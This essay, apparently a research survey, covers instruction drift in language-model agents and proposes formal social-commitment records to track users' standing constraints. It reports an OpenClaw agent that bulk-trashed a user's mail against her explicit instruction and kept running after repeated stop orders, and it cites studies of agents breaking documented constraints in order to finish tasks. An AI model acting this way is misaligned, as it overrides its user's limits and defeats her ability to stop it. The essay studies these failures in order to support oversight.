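# Formal commitment tracking and instruction drift in language model agents

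## What does it mean for an agent to drift from its user's constraints?

Instruction drift is the tendency of a language model agent to depart further and further, over a long task, from instructions that its user gave earlier and never withdrew. People now leave such agents to sort mail, write software or do research for hours at a time, and often look only at the result, so drift can go unnoticed for some time. Researchers in multi-agent systems, an older branch of computer science about how independent programs interact, developed formal records of what one party owes another, and these might be used to catch drift.

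A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot uses one to produce an answer, then waits for the user's next message. An agent connects the same kind of model to tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a message. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

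Each pass through the loop begins when the software sends the model the text of the task so far: the user's instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of earlier tool calls. The model then either replies or asks to use a tool. If it asks for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and starts another pass. One message from the user can set off hundreds of actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves more room for them to misread what the user wanted.

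The text that the model receives is its only working memory of the task, and the maximum size of that text is called the context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. The user's messages share this space with the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, every tool result and the model's own output. If an average email takes 500 tokens, an agent can fill a million-token window by reading 2,000 of them. The user's sentence saying what not to do takes up perhaps twenty tokens.

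Long tasks therefore outgrow the window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces the agent's earlier history with a shorter summary, usually written by a language model. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe compaction as starting when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is a fraction that the developer picks. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, α comes to 0.75 with a million-token window, according to the project's documentation page, *Compaction*. A history of 750,000 tokens is about three million characters long, but OpenClaw's built-in summariser receives at most 160,000 characters, roughly a twentieth of the total. In the present version, half of that allowance goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older messages,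 because those contain requests and corrections. The complete history stays on disk, but the model doesn't see it on the next pass.

After compaction, the agent relies on what the summary keeps. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later, and prohibitions are very often such details. Wang and colleagues describe compactors as favouring continuity of the task, which covers its objective, the state of the work and the next steps, but not a rule against deleting mail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents in long tasks, similarly argues that tuning a compression method to keep task-relevant information does not favour keeping a constraint that never comes up again until the agent violates it.

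### Goals, standing constraints and drift

A standing constraint is a user's instruction that stays in force over later steps until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. Wang and colleagues, who call such instructions side constraints, distinguish them from the goal of the task by what happens when they are removed: the goal stays the same, but different behaviour becomes acceptable. In their example, a user asks an agent to email Sarah that the user will be late, and to show a draft before sending anything from now on. The goal is to tell Sarah, and the rule about drafts is a standing constraint that also applies to the next email, even if it goes to someone else about another subject. Some standing constraints are prohibitions, which say what the agent must not do, and others are requirements, which say what it must do. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints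 Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance with prohibitions falls as a conversation grows longer, while compliance with requirements holds up.

Much of the existing research on drift concerns the agent's goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal set by its instructions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a similar notion, task drift, in which the agent changes its governing objective without authorisation. An agent that is supposed to read papers but starts writing and sending emails has drifted in this sense. If an agent fixing a login bug also updates a related security library, it has not drifted, because it is still working on the bug.

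Neither definition fully covers departure from a standing constraint. An agent can make good progress towards exactly the goal its user set while breaking every rule about how to reach it. A measure of that progress would not reveal the violations, and might even improve, since an agent that skips an approval step finishes sooner.

Drift also differs from a single violation. An agent that must keep its replies under 100 words and once writes 104 has violated the constraint but has not necessarily drifted. An agent drifts when it violates the constraint more often, or by larger margins, as the task goes on. Establishing this requires comparing the agent's conduct at different points in the task, which is hard for a user who looks in twice a day.

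Agents can also drift without compaction, failing to follow a constraint that is still in the context word for word. Models recall information less accurately as the context fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which studies safety constraints that agents overlook when they resume a long task, cites several studies as evidence that a large context window does not guarantee reliable use of earlier information. A full window does not explain every breakdown, however. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear relation to how full the window was.

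Earlier departures from the user's constraints can also lead to later ones if they are in the agent's context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a stock-trading simulation in which recent agents mostly held to their goal under direct pressure to abandon it. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, these agents often continued in the same direction.

Retention means that the constraint is still in the context or that the agent can restate it, whereas compliance means that the agent's behaviour obeys the constraint.

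### The OpenClaw inbox incident

The best-known case of a lost constraint involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had been running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home, where it had handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she began using it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced these words and her screenshots on a blog.

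The screenshots show the agent running commands to trash mail in bulk. One command, which it labelled a "nuclear option", was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

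Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), written for Fortune, reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers to an attempt to delete emails. The agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, in a message quoted in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* (Landymore).

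According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. No published log confirms her diagnosis, but it fits how compaction works. A small inbox would not have filled the context window, so the instruction would have stayed there throughout the weeks of testing. Wang and colleagues have since reproduced the failure in a laboratory inbox.

The compaction that removed the first instruction does not explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. Those orders came while the deletions were under way, so the compaction cannot have removed them too. The screenshots do not show whether the orders reached the model while its loop was running. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", and her messages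 contained more than that one word. A leftover "be proactive" instruction may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the instructions of this kind she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but was unsure whether she had missed one.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Read literally, this contradicts her account, but it is weak evidence because her question had just put the instruction back into the context, and a model can produce such an admission from the question alone.

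Other users have reported similar behaviour. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in a coding agent, cites an October 2025 bug report from a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, who complained that the agent carried out its own plan without approval after an automatic compaction. Such reports show that people run into the problem, but not how often.

Yue's case is a borderline example of drift under the definition above. If her explanation is right, the agent lost the constraint at a single moment and then violated it repeatedly, so the rate of violation rose suddenly, whereas in other cases it might rise gradually. The agent's goal did not change, since it was still clearing out an inbox as assigned.

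Yue also caught it within minutes, because she happened to be reading its messages. Most users probably supervise less closely, and there is some evidence that this matters. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models operations tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented constraint. Persistence, the trained tendency to keep working until a task is complete, raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high whether the user was silent, agreed to everything or expressed trust when delegating. It fell to roughly the level without persistence only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next, which is the kind of work people use agents to avoid. These tasks force a choice between finishing and complying, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work.

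### An inbox assistant with three instructions

A smaller version of Yue's situation makes the problem easier to work with. A user asks an agent to sort an inbox and gives it three instructions:

(a) delete nothing until I approve;

(b) when the sorting is finished, send Alice a summary within an hour;

(c) keep every reply under 100 words.

The first constraint is a prohibition that the user can lift. A single violation may do all the harm, and the user may not discover it until a particular message turns out to be missing. The second is a requirement that takes effect only when the sorting ends, and then has a deadline. Because it comes due once, the agent can fail to meet it within one task but can hardly drift from it. If the agent fails, Alice never receives an email that she may not have been expecting. The third applies to every reply. Replies of 70, 85, 98, 110 and 130 words would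 be drift in the full sense, and the user could easily read all five without noticing the trend.

In multi-agent systems research, a social commitment is a publicly recorded obligation of one party, the debtor, to another, the creditor, to satisfy some condition. *Empty Commitments* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Singh and others from 1999 onwards. One might apply it here because an agent that accepts instruction (a) takes on a definite obligation to the user. A program outside the model could record that obligation and check each action against it, regardless of how compaction changes the agent's context.

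In the scripted workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models continued to keep promises after the creditor had released them, while larger models dropped promises on anyone's direct say-so. A model's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it still owes and to whom, which is a practical reason to keep the record of its commitments outside the model.

A record of commitments might show drift that the user does not notice. Parts of the example look easy to track, since mail software can log every deletion and any program can count the words in a reply. Approval is harder to track. If the agent proposes forty deletions and the user answers "looks good, thanks", someone or something has to decide whether the user was permitting the deletions or complimenting the sorting. Until then, the program cannot classify the deletions that follow.

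## What is a social commitment, and what can happen to it?

Whether "looks good, thanks" permits forty deletions depends on what the agent owes the user and on which events can change that. The theory of social commitments has definite rules for both. Its usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, read this as the debtor committing to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. A merchant who offers to deliver a book once a customer has paid takes on the commitment

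C(merchant, customer, payment, delivery).

The debtor and the creditor are two different agents, which can be people, organisations or programs. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. In an example from Singh's essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, even though the customer gets the package. Likewise, the inbox assistant owes its summary to the user, although Alice receives it.

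The antecedent and the consequent are conditions, statements that can be true or false, and it does not matter who makes them true. For example, an insurer may commit to paying a driver's medical bills if the driver is injured, even though nobody is trying to cause the injury. The antecedent must not logically guarantee the consequent or rule it out. A promise that the light will be on if the light is on would commit nobody to anything, as Singh points out in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008). If the antecedent is simply "true", the commitment is unconditional.

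Telang and colleagues also assume that a condition, once true, stays true, as with "the package has arrived by 11am". "The door is open" does not qualify because the door can close again. If the package has not arrived before 11am, the statement about it can still become true. If 11am passes without a package, the statement stays false, and a commitment to deliver by then has failed. Promises to keep something true over a period need separate treatment, which the same three researchers gave them in *Maintenance commitments* (2023).

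A commitment binds only the party who makes it. A merchant who commits to supplying a coffee for $9 has not committed anyone to buying it. A purchase therefore usually involves a second commitment, C(customer, merchant, delivery, payment), which the customer makes by accepting the offer.

### The seven operations

Singh's slides for the course *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019) list seven operations on a commitment: create, detach, discharge, cancel, release, delegate and assign.

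The debtor creates a commitment, usually just by saying so, as when the merchant makes the offer. No agent can commit another, so a user's instruction binds an assistant only if the assistant accepts it or has already agreed to follow the user's instructions.

A commitment detaches when its antecedent becomes true. Once the customer has paid, the merchant owes the book unconditionally. Detachment can also happen in stages. A pharmacy might commit to delivering medicine if a customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to delivering on payment alone. Singh writes this as C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u), where r is the prescription, s the payment and u the delivery. This step is safe only if the prescription is still valid when the payment arrives, which is one reason to assume that conditions stay true once they are met.

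Discharge occurs when the consequent becomes true. As Singh (1999) notes in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, it is the only change of this kind that a party cannot generally make with words alone. A debtor can create or cancel a commitment by declaring it, but a merchant cannot deliver a book by announcing that it has arrived. Similarly, if an assistant has committed to sending Alice a summary, saying "I've sent Alice the summary" does not discharge the commitment unless the summary was sent.

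A commitment ends without being fulfilled when the debtor cancels it or the creditor releases the debtor from it. In Singh's 1999 account, the group in which the commitment arose may also release the debtor, and a release counts as neither success nor failure. If Alice writes back that she doesn't need a summary, the assistant still owes it, because only the user or someone with authority over the arrangement can release the assistant from the commitment.

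Delegation replaces the debtor, for example when the merchant passes the delivery to a courier. In Singh's slides, the original debtor stays ultimately responsible, so a customer whose book never arrives can still complain to the merchant. The same rule would keep a main agent responsible for work it hands to other agents. Singh's writings differ on who performs the delegation. In the 1999 account, the new debtor or the group does, which makes it harder to commit someone else to a job without their agreement. In the later essay, the old debtor does.

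Assignment replaces the creditor. If the customer transfers the order to a friend, the merchant then owes the book to the friend, who can waive delivery.

### The life cycle of a purchase

Telang and colleagues diagram the possible histories of a commitment using eight states. They leave out delegation and assignment for simplicity, and they add the debtor's ability to suspend a commitment and reactivate it later. A commitment is active while it is conditional or detached.

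| State before | Event | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Null | The debtor creates the commitment while the antecedent is false | Conditional |
| Null | The debtor creates it when the antecedent is already true | Detached |
| Conditional | The antecedent becomes true | Detached |
| Conditional | The antecedent can no longer become true | Expired |
| Conditional | The debtor cancels | Terminated |
| Detached | The debtor cancels | Violated |
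| Detached | The consequent can no longer become true | Violated |
| Conditional or detached | The consequent becomes true | Satisfied |
| Conditional or detached | The creditor releases the debtor | Terminated |
| Conditional or detached | The debtor suspends the commitment | Pending |
| Pending | The debtor reactivates it | Conditional or detached |

Suppose the merchant offers to deliver a book by next Wednesday to a customer who pays by Friday. The commitment is null until the merchant makes the offer on Monday, when it becomes conditional. On Tuesday the merchant can't find the book and suspends the offer, so the commitment becomes pending. The book turns up on Wednesday, and the merchant reactivates the commitment. The customer pays on Thursday, which detaches the commitment, and the book arrives the following Monday, which satisfies it.

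The same offer can end in other ways. It expires if Friday passes without a payment. It terminates if the merchant withdraws it on Wednesday or the customer declines it. If the customer pays but the book hasn't arrived by the following Wednesday, the merchant has violated the commitment. The merchant might also send the book before any payment, and the commitment would then go straight from conditional to satisfied. Whether the customer then has to pay depends on the second commitment, from customer to merchant.

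Cancelling thus has two different results. Before the customer pays, the merchant does not yet owe a delivery, and withdrawing takes away only an offer. After the payment, the customer has met the condition and the merchant owes the book, so backing out is a failure to deliver. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, turn the distinction into two logical rules, where p is the antecedent:

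terminated ← released ∨ (¬p ∧ cancelled)

violated ← p ∧ cancelled

A commitment is terminated if the creditor has released it, or if the debtor has cancelled it and p is false. It is violated if the debtor has cancelled it and p is true. These rules use the current value of p, not its value when the debtor cancelled. If a customer pays for a book after the merchant has withdrawn the offer, the rules reclassify a harmless withdrawal as a violation. A program that tracks commitments therefore has to record the order of events as well as the events.

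Cancelling a commitment violates it only if the antecedent is already true, and this is only a rough guide to harm. If a customer crosses town to pay in cash and the merchant withdraws the offer at the door, the customer has lost an afternoon, but the commitment merely terminates because the customer has not yet paid. The antecedent of an unconditional commitment is true from the start, so the commitment is detached as soon as the debtor creates it, and the debtor can never cancel it without violating it.

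A suspended (pending) commitment cannot be violated, because the diagram has no arrow from pending to violated. *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2011) specifies that a debtor must reactivate a pending commitment before cancelling it, but nothing in the life cycle makes the debtor reactivate it. A merchant could take the payment, suspend the commitment and let the delivery date pass. The customer could not release the merchant in the meantime, since release applies only to active commitments. Anyone who uses this life cycle to check on a debtor needs a further rule about when the debtor may suspend a commitment.

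Creditors sometimes waive only part of what they are owed. Telang and colleagues handle this by comparing commitments by strength. C(x, y, r, u) is stronger than C(x, y, s, v) if s entails r and u entails v, meaning the debtor promises at least as much and requires no more in return. For example, a commitment to deliver a book and a pen on payment is stronger than a commitment to deliver only the book on payment. Satisfying a commitment also satisfies every weaker one, and violating or terminating a commitment also violates or terminates every stronger one. If the customer waives the pen, the commitment to deliver both items terminates, but the weaker commitment to deliver the book can stay in force. If a record held only the combined commitment, the waiver would also remove the commitment to deliver the book.

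### Private and public commitment

An older idea of commitment in artificial intelligence concerned a single agent and its own plans. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) described an agent's commitment to its goals by specifying when it can drop them. The theory centres on the persistent goal. According to a 1994 summary, *Cohen and Levesque - intention*, an agent has a persistent goal of φ if it has the goal that φ eventually becomes true, believes that φ is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes that φ is true or never will be.

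Every clause of that definition refers to the agent's own beliefs and goals. Suppose the inbox assistant wrongly believes that it has sent the summary to Alice. It can then drop the goal without violating the definition, but it still owes the user the summary. An agent can also pursue a goal for weeks without having promised it to anyone.

Cohen and Levesque did try to extend their theory to relations between agents. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, a companion chapter, derived a preliminary account of commitments between agents from one agent's beliefs about another's intentions. Singh, by contrast, argued in a 1991 memo, *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, that researchers must not conflate an agent's internal commitments with its commitments to others. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into the field, likewise held that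 one cannot reduce social relations to states of mind.

Singh's essay has several examples of how the two kinds differ. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. A trustworthy friend promises a ride to the airport and doesn't turn up, perhaps because of an emergency. The friend may have been sincere and may deserve no blame, but the promise is broken, and an observer can establish that without knowing what the friend believed.

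Singh also argues that a commitment does not consist of mutual belief, in which both parties believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the offer binds Bianca even if Alessia suspects Bianca isn't serious. Under the mutual-belief theory, a doubt at even the hundredth level of nesting would dissolve the commitment. Also, agents whose messages have unpredictable delays cannot, in general, establish mutual belief by exchanging more messages.

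Castelfranchi's position is less purely public than Singh's, because he requires the creditor to want the promised condition, both parties to know this, and the creditor to accept the commitment before it exists. He worries that without acceptance, an agent could make a threat by "committing" to harm somebody. Singh answers that the victim of such a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor, and that requiring acceptance would leave an offer without a clear status until the other side replied. A university that mails an offer of a research assistantship, for instance, is bound before the student opens the letter. Singh's view fits standing offers better, but the dispute hardly matters for an assistant that follows instructions, because the creditor has already asked for the commitment.

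The argument most relevant to language models comes from *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), where Singh objects that nobody can check an agent's beliefs and intentions without access to its internal construction, and that even complete knowledge of the construction does not uniquely determine what the agent believes. He was writing about trade between programs from different vendors, but the objection applies at least as well to language models. A model's developers can inspect every parameter and still cannot reliably tell whether it intends to respect a user's instruction. Asking the model is not much better, as the OpenClaw agent's ready confession to Summer Yue shows. The commands that agent sent to the mail server are easier to check than its intentions.

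Singh requires that commitments and their conditions be "evaluated in the world, not in the mind of any agent", except where the condition is itself about a mental state. He contrasts a promise to make the sky green with one to make the sky appear green to the creditor. The second depends partly on the creditor's mind, as do many ordinary requests. For example, it is hard to check from a mail log whether an agent wrote replies that the user would be happy to sign. It is also hard to tell from public evidence why an agent violated a commitment. An agent that lost an instruction during compaction and one that kept it but disobeyed may send identical delete commands, and both have violated the same commitment.

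Agents also make commitments about facts. Singh distinguishes practical commitments, in which the debtor commits to bringing something about, from dialectical commitments, in which the debtor commits to a claim being true. An assistant that falsely reports sending the summary violates both kinds, because it did not send the summary and the outgoing mail disproves its claim that it did.

### Contexts and metacommitments

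Although a commitment is public, the two parties can still dispute it. The merchant may insist that the parcel was delivered, or that a flood excuses the delay. Singh's 1999 account therefore places each commitment inside a group, called its context. His notation, C(x, y, G, p), also has four places, but the third is the context group G and the fourth is the condition p that discharges the commitment. The group supplies the norms that apply to both parties and serves as a court of appeals between them. Singh calls such a group, together with its roles and their commitments, a sphere of commitment.

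An online marketplace such as eBay is the standard example. In the later essay, a merchant cancels an order the customer has already paid for. If a tsunami has destroyed the factory and the merchant refunds the money, the marketplace may accept the cancellation as legitimate. If the merchant has found a buyer who will pay more, the marketplace may revoke the merchant's credentials or go to court. Under the life cycle, both cancellations are violations, and the context decides what should follow.

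An adjudicator also needs evidence, so the context is a natural witness if it can observe the relevant events. A marketplace that processes payments can see the customer pay but may have to rely on a courier to report the delivery. According to Singh's course slides, no central store generally holds the state of all commitments, so the parties can have conflicting versions. Telang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents communicate synchronously, which they compare to placing a common store between the agents. For a user and an assistant, the software that runs the assistant could keep that store, since it already handles every message and tool call.

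The norms of a context can themselves take the form of commitments. A metacommitment is a commitment that refers to other commitments, and it can regulate who may create, cancel or release them. Singh gives the example of an agent whose role requires it to be helpful: whenever another member of the group makes a request, the agent must create a commitment to fulfil it. For an assistant serving one user, the rule would be

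request(user, assistant, p) ⇒ create(assistant, C(assistant, user, G, p)).

By taking on the role, the assistant agrees in advance to be bound by the user's requests, so its commitments are consistent with the principle that no agent can commit another. Because this agreement covers only the user's requests, a stranger's email asking the assistant to forward a password creates no commitment.

Other policies govern how a commitment can end. The group may forbid the debtor to cancel, allow cancellation at will, or allow it only on some condition, such as the cancellation of a related order. It may also grant a party a power, which Singh analyses as the group's commitment to make a change that the party requests. For example, a marketplace could let buyers ask it to release them from paying sellers who never shipped. Since the debtor can break a metacommitment too, a further commitment often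 specifies the remedy. In the slides, a merchant who fails to honour a discount quote must refund the payment within nine days of the violation.

Singh prefers remedies to prevention. He says that physically stopping agents from breaking their commitments, which he calls regimentation, overrides their autonomy and generally removes the need to model commitments at all. The point about autonomy makes sense for independent traders but has much less force for a personal assistant, which has no business of its own to protect. Singh also concedes that prevention may suit a cooperative system built by a single engineer. Even there, prevention has limits, because software can block a delete command before it runs but has nothing to block when the assistant fails to write a summary. The user would find out about the missing summary only from a record showing that it was due.

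## How can a user's constraints be written as commitments?

Someone has to turn the user's sentence into an entry before a record can show that Alice's summary is overdue. The notation C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) works well for this instruction because the assistant has to bring about a single event. Researchers call such a promise an achievement commitment. "Delete nothing until I approve" is harder to write this way because no single event fulfils it, and the assistant has to comply at every step until the user approves.

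### Maintenance commitments

One could write a lasting promise as an achievement commitment whose consequent is "always p". Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2021), in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, argue that this fails for ordinary promises such as keeping a lawn green. If the grass turns brown in July, "always green" is false from then on, and nothing the gardener does in August can change that. The owner probably wants the gardener to revive the grass and carry on. The three researchers therefore define maintaining a condition as keeping it from becoming false or, if it does become false, making it true again. They write a maintenance commitment as

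S(x, y, l, m, d).

In the commitment S(x, y, l, m, d), the debtor x commits to the creditor y that, if the antecedent l holds, x will maintain the condition m until the discharge condition d becomes true. For example, a gardener could commit to keeping an owner's lawn green until the end of the year if paid, written as S(gardener, owner, payment, green lawn, end of year).

The life cycle resembles that of an achievement commitment, with one new state called Sustain. If m becomes false while the commitment is detached, the commitment moves to Sustain, and it returns to detached once m is true again. This can happen any number of times. The commitment is satisfied when d becomes true.

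In the paper's main example, an aircraft engine manufacturer commits to an airline to keep an engine running until their contract expires, and the airline pays for this. When the engine fails, the commitment moves to Sustain. The manufacturer adopts the goal of getting the engine running and repairs it, and the commitment becomes detached again. The manufacturer has not violated the commitment, even though the airline was without the engine for a while.

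Telang and colleagues use two sets of rules. Life cycle rules specify how the state of a commitment must change when something happens. Practical rules describe what a sensible debtor may do about it, such as adopting a goal to restore a broken condition, or acting early if it expects the condition to break. They prove that a commitment never stays in Sustain forever, under assumptions that include all agents acting towards achieving their commitments and goals. An engineer who designs every agent in a system can perhaps guarantee that they act this way, but the user of a language model agent wants to check whether it does.

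The rule for violation has a related problem. A broken condition becomes a violation when

¬m ∧ Bₓ ⊨ ¬πₓ(m),

where Bₓ stands for the debtor's beliefs and πₓ for its method of looking ahead. In words, m is false and the debtor believes that m will not become true again. A gardener who wrongly expects the grass to recover would never violate the commitment, however long the lawn stayed brown. This fits badly with Singh's requirement that commitments be judged in the world and not in anyone's mind. A program outside the model cannot read the debtor's beliefs anyway, so it would need a public test instead, such as a time limit for restoring the condition.

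The 2021 life cycle removes one loophole, which let a debtor escape a violation by suspending the commitment first. It has no pending state, and a commitment counts as suspended when the agent is not acting on it.

*Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) offers an older and stricter treatment. It attaches a time interval to each condition and specifies whether the condition must hold throughout the interval or only at some moment within it. A condition that must hold throughout becomes permanently false at the first violation. This would be harsh on the gardener, but it suits a promise that an agent can break irreparably in one step.

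### The three instructions in formal terms

The inbox assistant's instructions need both kinds of commitment. They also need a time limit and a rule about who can end them, which the four-place notation leaves out. The definition in *Empty Commitments* adds a field for each. With these additions, the instructions become:

(a) S(assistant, user, true, ¬deleted(e), approved(e)), for every message e

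(b) C(assistant, user, finished(t), summary sent to Alice between t and t + 1 hour)

(c) C(assistant, user, sent(r), words(r) < 100), for every reply r

| | (a) Delete nothing until I approve | (b) Send Alice a summary | (c) Replies under 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Creditor | User | User | User |
| Trigger | None; in force at once | Sorting finishes, at time t | Assistant sends reply r |
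| Condition | Assistant has not deleted message e | Summary has gone to Alice | r has fewer than 100 words |
| End | User approves deleting e | Summary sent, or the hour is over | As soon as r is sent |
| Who can release | User | User | User |

Each formula resolves an ambiguity in the user's sentence. Instruction (a) might mean that one approval lifts the whole prohibition, or that each message needs its own. The formula requires approval for each message, so if the user approves forty deletions, every other message remains protected. This is safer because the user can easily approve more deletions but may be unable to recover a deleted message.

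The wording of the condition in (a) matters too. "The assistant has not deleted e" can never become true again after a deletion, so the first deletion is a violation. If the condition were "e is in the mailbox", an assistant could move a message to the trash and restore it, and the commitment would still be intact. The first wording more closely follows the user's instruction to delete nothing, which is a rule about actions. A program could still record the restoration as a remedy. If the prohibition expired when the job was over, the assistant would be free to delete everything as soon as it had finished sorting.

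In (a), approval is the planned end of the commitment, so the assistant has satisfied its promise. If the user instead says "never mind, delete whatever you like", this release terminates the commitment without counting as a success or a failure. The assistant may delete messages in either case, but only the first should be counted when calculating how often it keeps its promises.

For (b), someone has to define when the sorting is finished. If new mail keeps arriving, the sorting may never end, and an assistant that never declared itself finished would never owe the summary. One workable definition is that the sorting is finished once the assistant has labelled every message that was in the inbox when it started. Fornara and Colombetti also require the interval for the condition to come before the interval for the promised result, which rules out an early summary of half-finished work. The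 formula doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so an email with two vague sentences would satisfy it.

Instruction (c) can be written as a separate achievement commitment for each reply. Replies of 70, 85, 98, 110 and 130 words would then produce three satisfied commitments and two violated ones. It could also be written as a single maintenance commitment to keep the latest reply under 100 words until the job ends, but a reply of 110 words would only move that commitment to Sustain, and the next short reply would move it back. An assistant could therefore exceed the limit in every second reply without a violation. The user also has to say whether the limit covers the summary to Alice, which is not a reply to anything.

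Only the user can release the assistant from any of the three commitments. Suppose a colleague writes to the assistant, "Alice told me she doesn't need the summary." *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* treats a message like this as evidence about what someone else has said, which does not itself release the assistant, so the assistant should ask the creditor, who is the user and not Alice. The colleague cannot revive a commitment either. If the user cancels the summary and the colleague then says to go ahead, the summary remains cancelled.

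### Which constraints resist translation?

The three instructions are convenient examples because a program can count words and log deletions. Wang and colleagues cover a wider range of what they call side constraints, which are a user's requirements or preferences about how a system carries out a task. These are much the same as standing constraints. Instruction (b), which the assistant fulfils once, is closer to a delayed part of the task. Wang and colleagues sort side constraints into five categories, with three examples each. The table gives one example from each category, slightly reworded, and adds what a program would need to check it.

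| Category | What the constraint limits | Example | What a program needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent does | Draft emails but let me send them | The log of tool calls |
| Information | What the agent reveals or passes on | Don't write my phone number into any file | A search of everything it writes |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Search the web before answering | The order of logged events |
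| Preference | Which of several adequate options it picks | Cite primary sources, not secondary ones | Knowledge of the options it had |
| Output | The form and style of its text | Use bullet points only | The text itself |

Action constraints generally translate best into commitments, because the software around the model carries out the actions and can record each one. But some are still hard to check. For example, if a constraint tells the agent to run commands without asking for confirmation, a program has to recognise a request for confirmation, which an agent can phrase in many ways. Similarly, a search for a phone number would miss one spelled out in words.

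Process constraints are easy to check if the process leaves a trace. A web search appears in the log, but "think about my privacy before you answer" does not correspond to any event. Singh gives a similar example of a merchant who commits to supplying a cello string. The merchant might have an internal policy of selling the oldest string in stock, but Singh advises against including that policy in the commitment because the customer could never find out which string was the oldest. Similarly, a user who cares about privacy will get a more useful entry by naming the information that must stay out of the answer.

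A preference applies only when the agent has a choice. If a user prefers primary sources but the primary source is lost, citing a secondary one does not violate the preference. The commitment's antecedent must therefore include the condition that a usable primary source exists, and the record of the agent's actions will not always show whether that condition was met.

Wang and colleagues describe output constraints as limits on verifiable surface properties of a response, but they include tone and intended audience, which are not easy to verify. For example, "keep it professional" can be written as C(assistant, user, sent(r), professional(r)) for every reply r, but no program can look up whether a reply is professional. A second language model or the user could judge each reply. One could also replace the word with rules that are easy to check, such as no slang, no emojis and no first names,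 but a reply that follows all of these can still be insulting, and it would be recorded as fully compliant. Keeping the user's original words next to the substitute rules would at least let a reader see what the rules leave out.

Natural constraints are often less precise than invented ones. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from GitHub, a site where programmers report and discuss software problems. One user told the agent to "just ignore the runtime errors about being unable to send the tracing information". A formula for this constraint would have to define which errors those are and what counts as ignoring them, including whether the agent may mention them in its final report. The user didn't specify this.

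### When does an order become a promise?

All the formulas so far assume that the assistant is already committed, but the user has only given an order, and in commitment theory no agent can commit another. For Fornara and Colombetti, a request instead creates a precommitment. The hearer can turn it into a commitment by accepting it ("Yes, sure") or cancel it by refusing. If the hearer does neither before a time-out, the precommitment lapses. Someone who is asked to close the door can also simply close it, which counts as fulfilling the precommitment without explicit acceptance.

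The shortcut applies only when the request describes an action. It works for "send Alice a summary" but not for "delete nothing", because no particular action amounts to not deleting. If the assistant replies, "I'll start with the newsletters," it has neither accepted nor refused the prohibition. Under a literal reading of the rules, the precommitment would lapse and the prohibition would never come into force, although almost any user would think it had.

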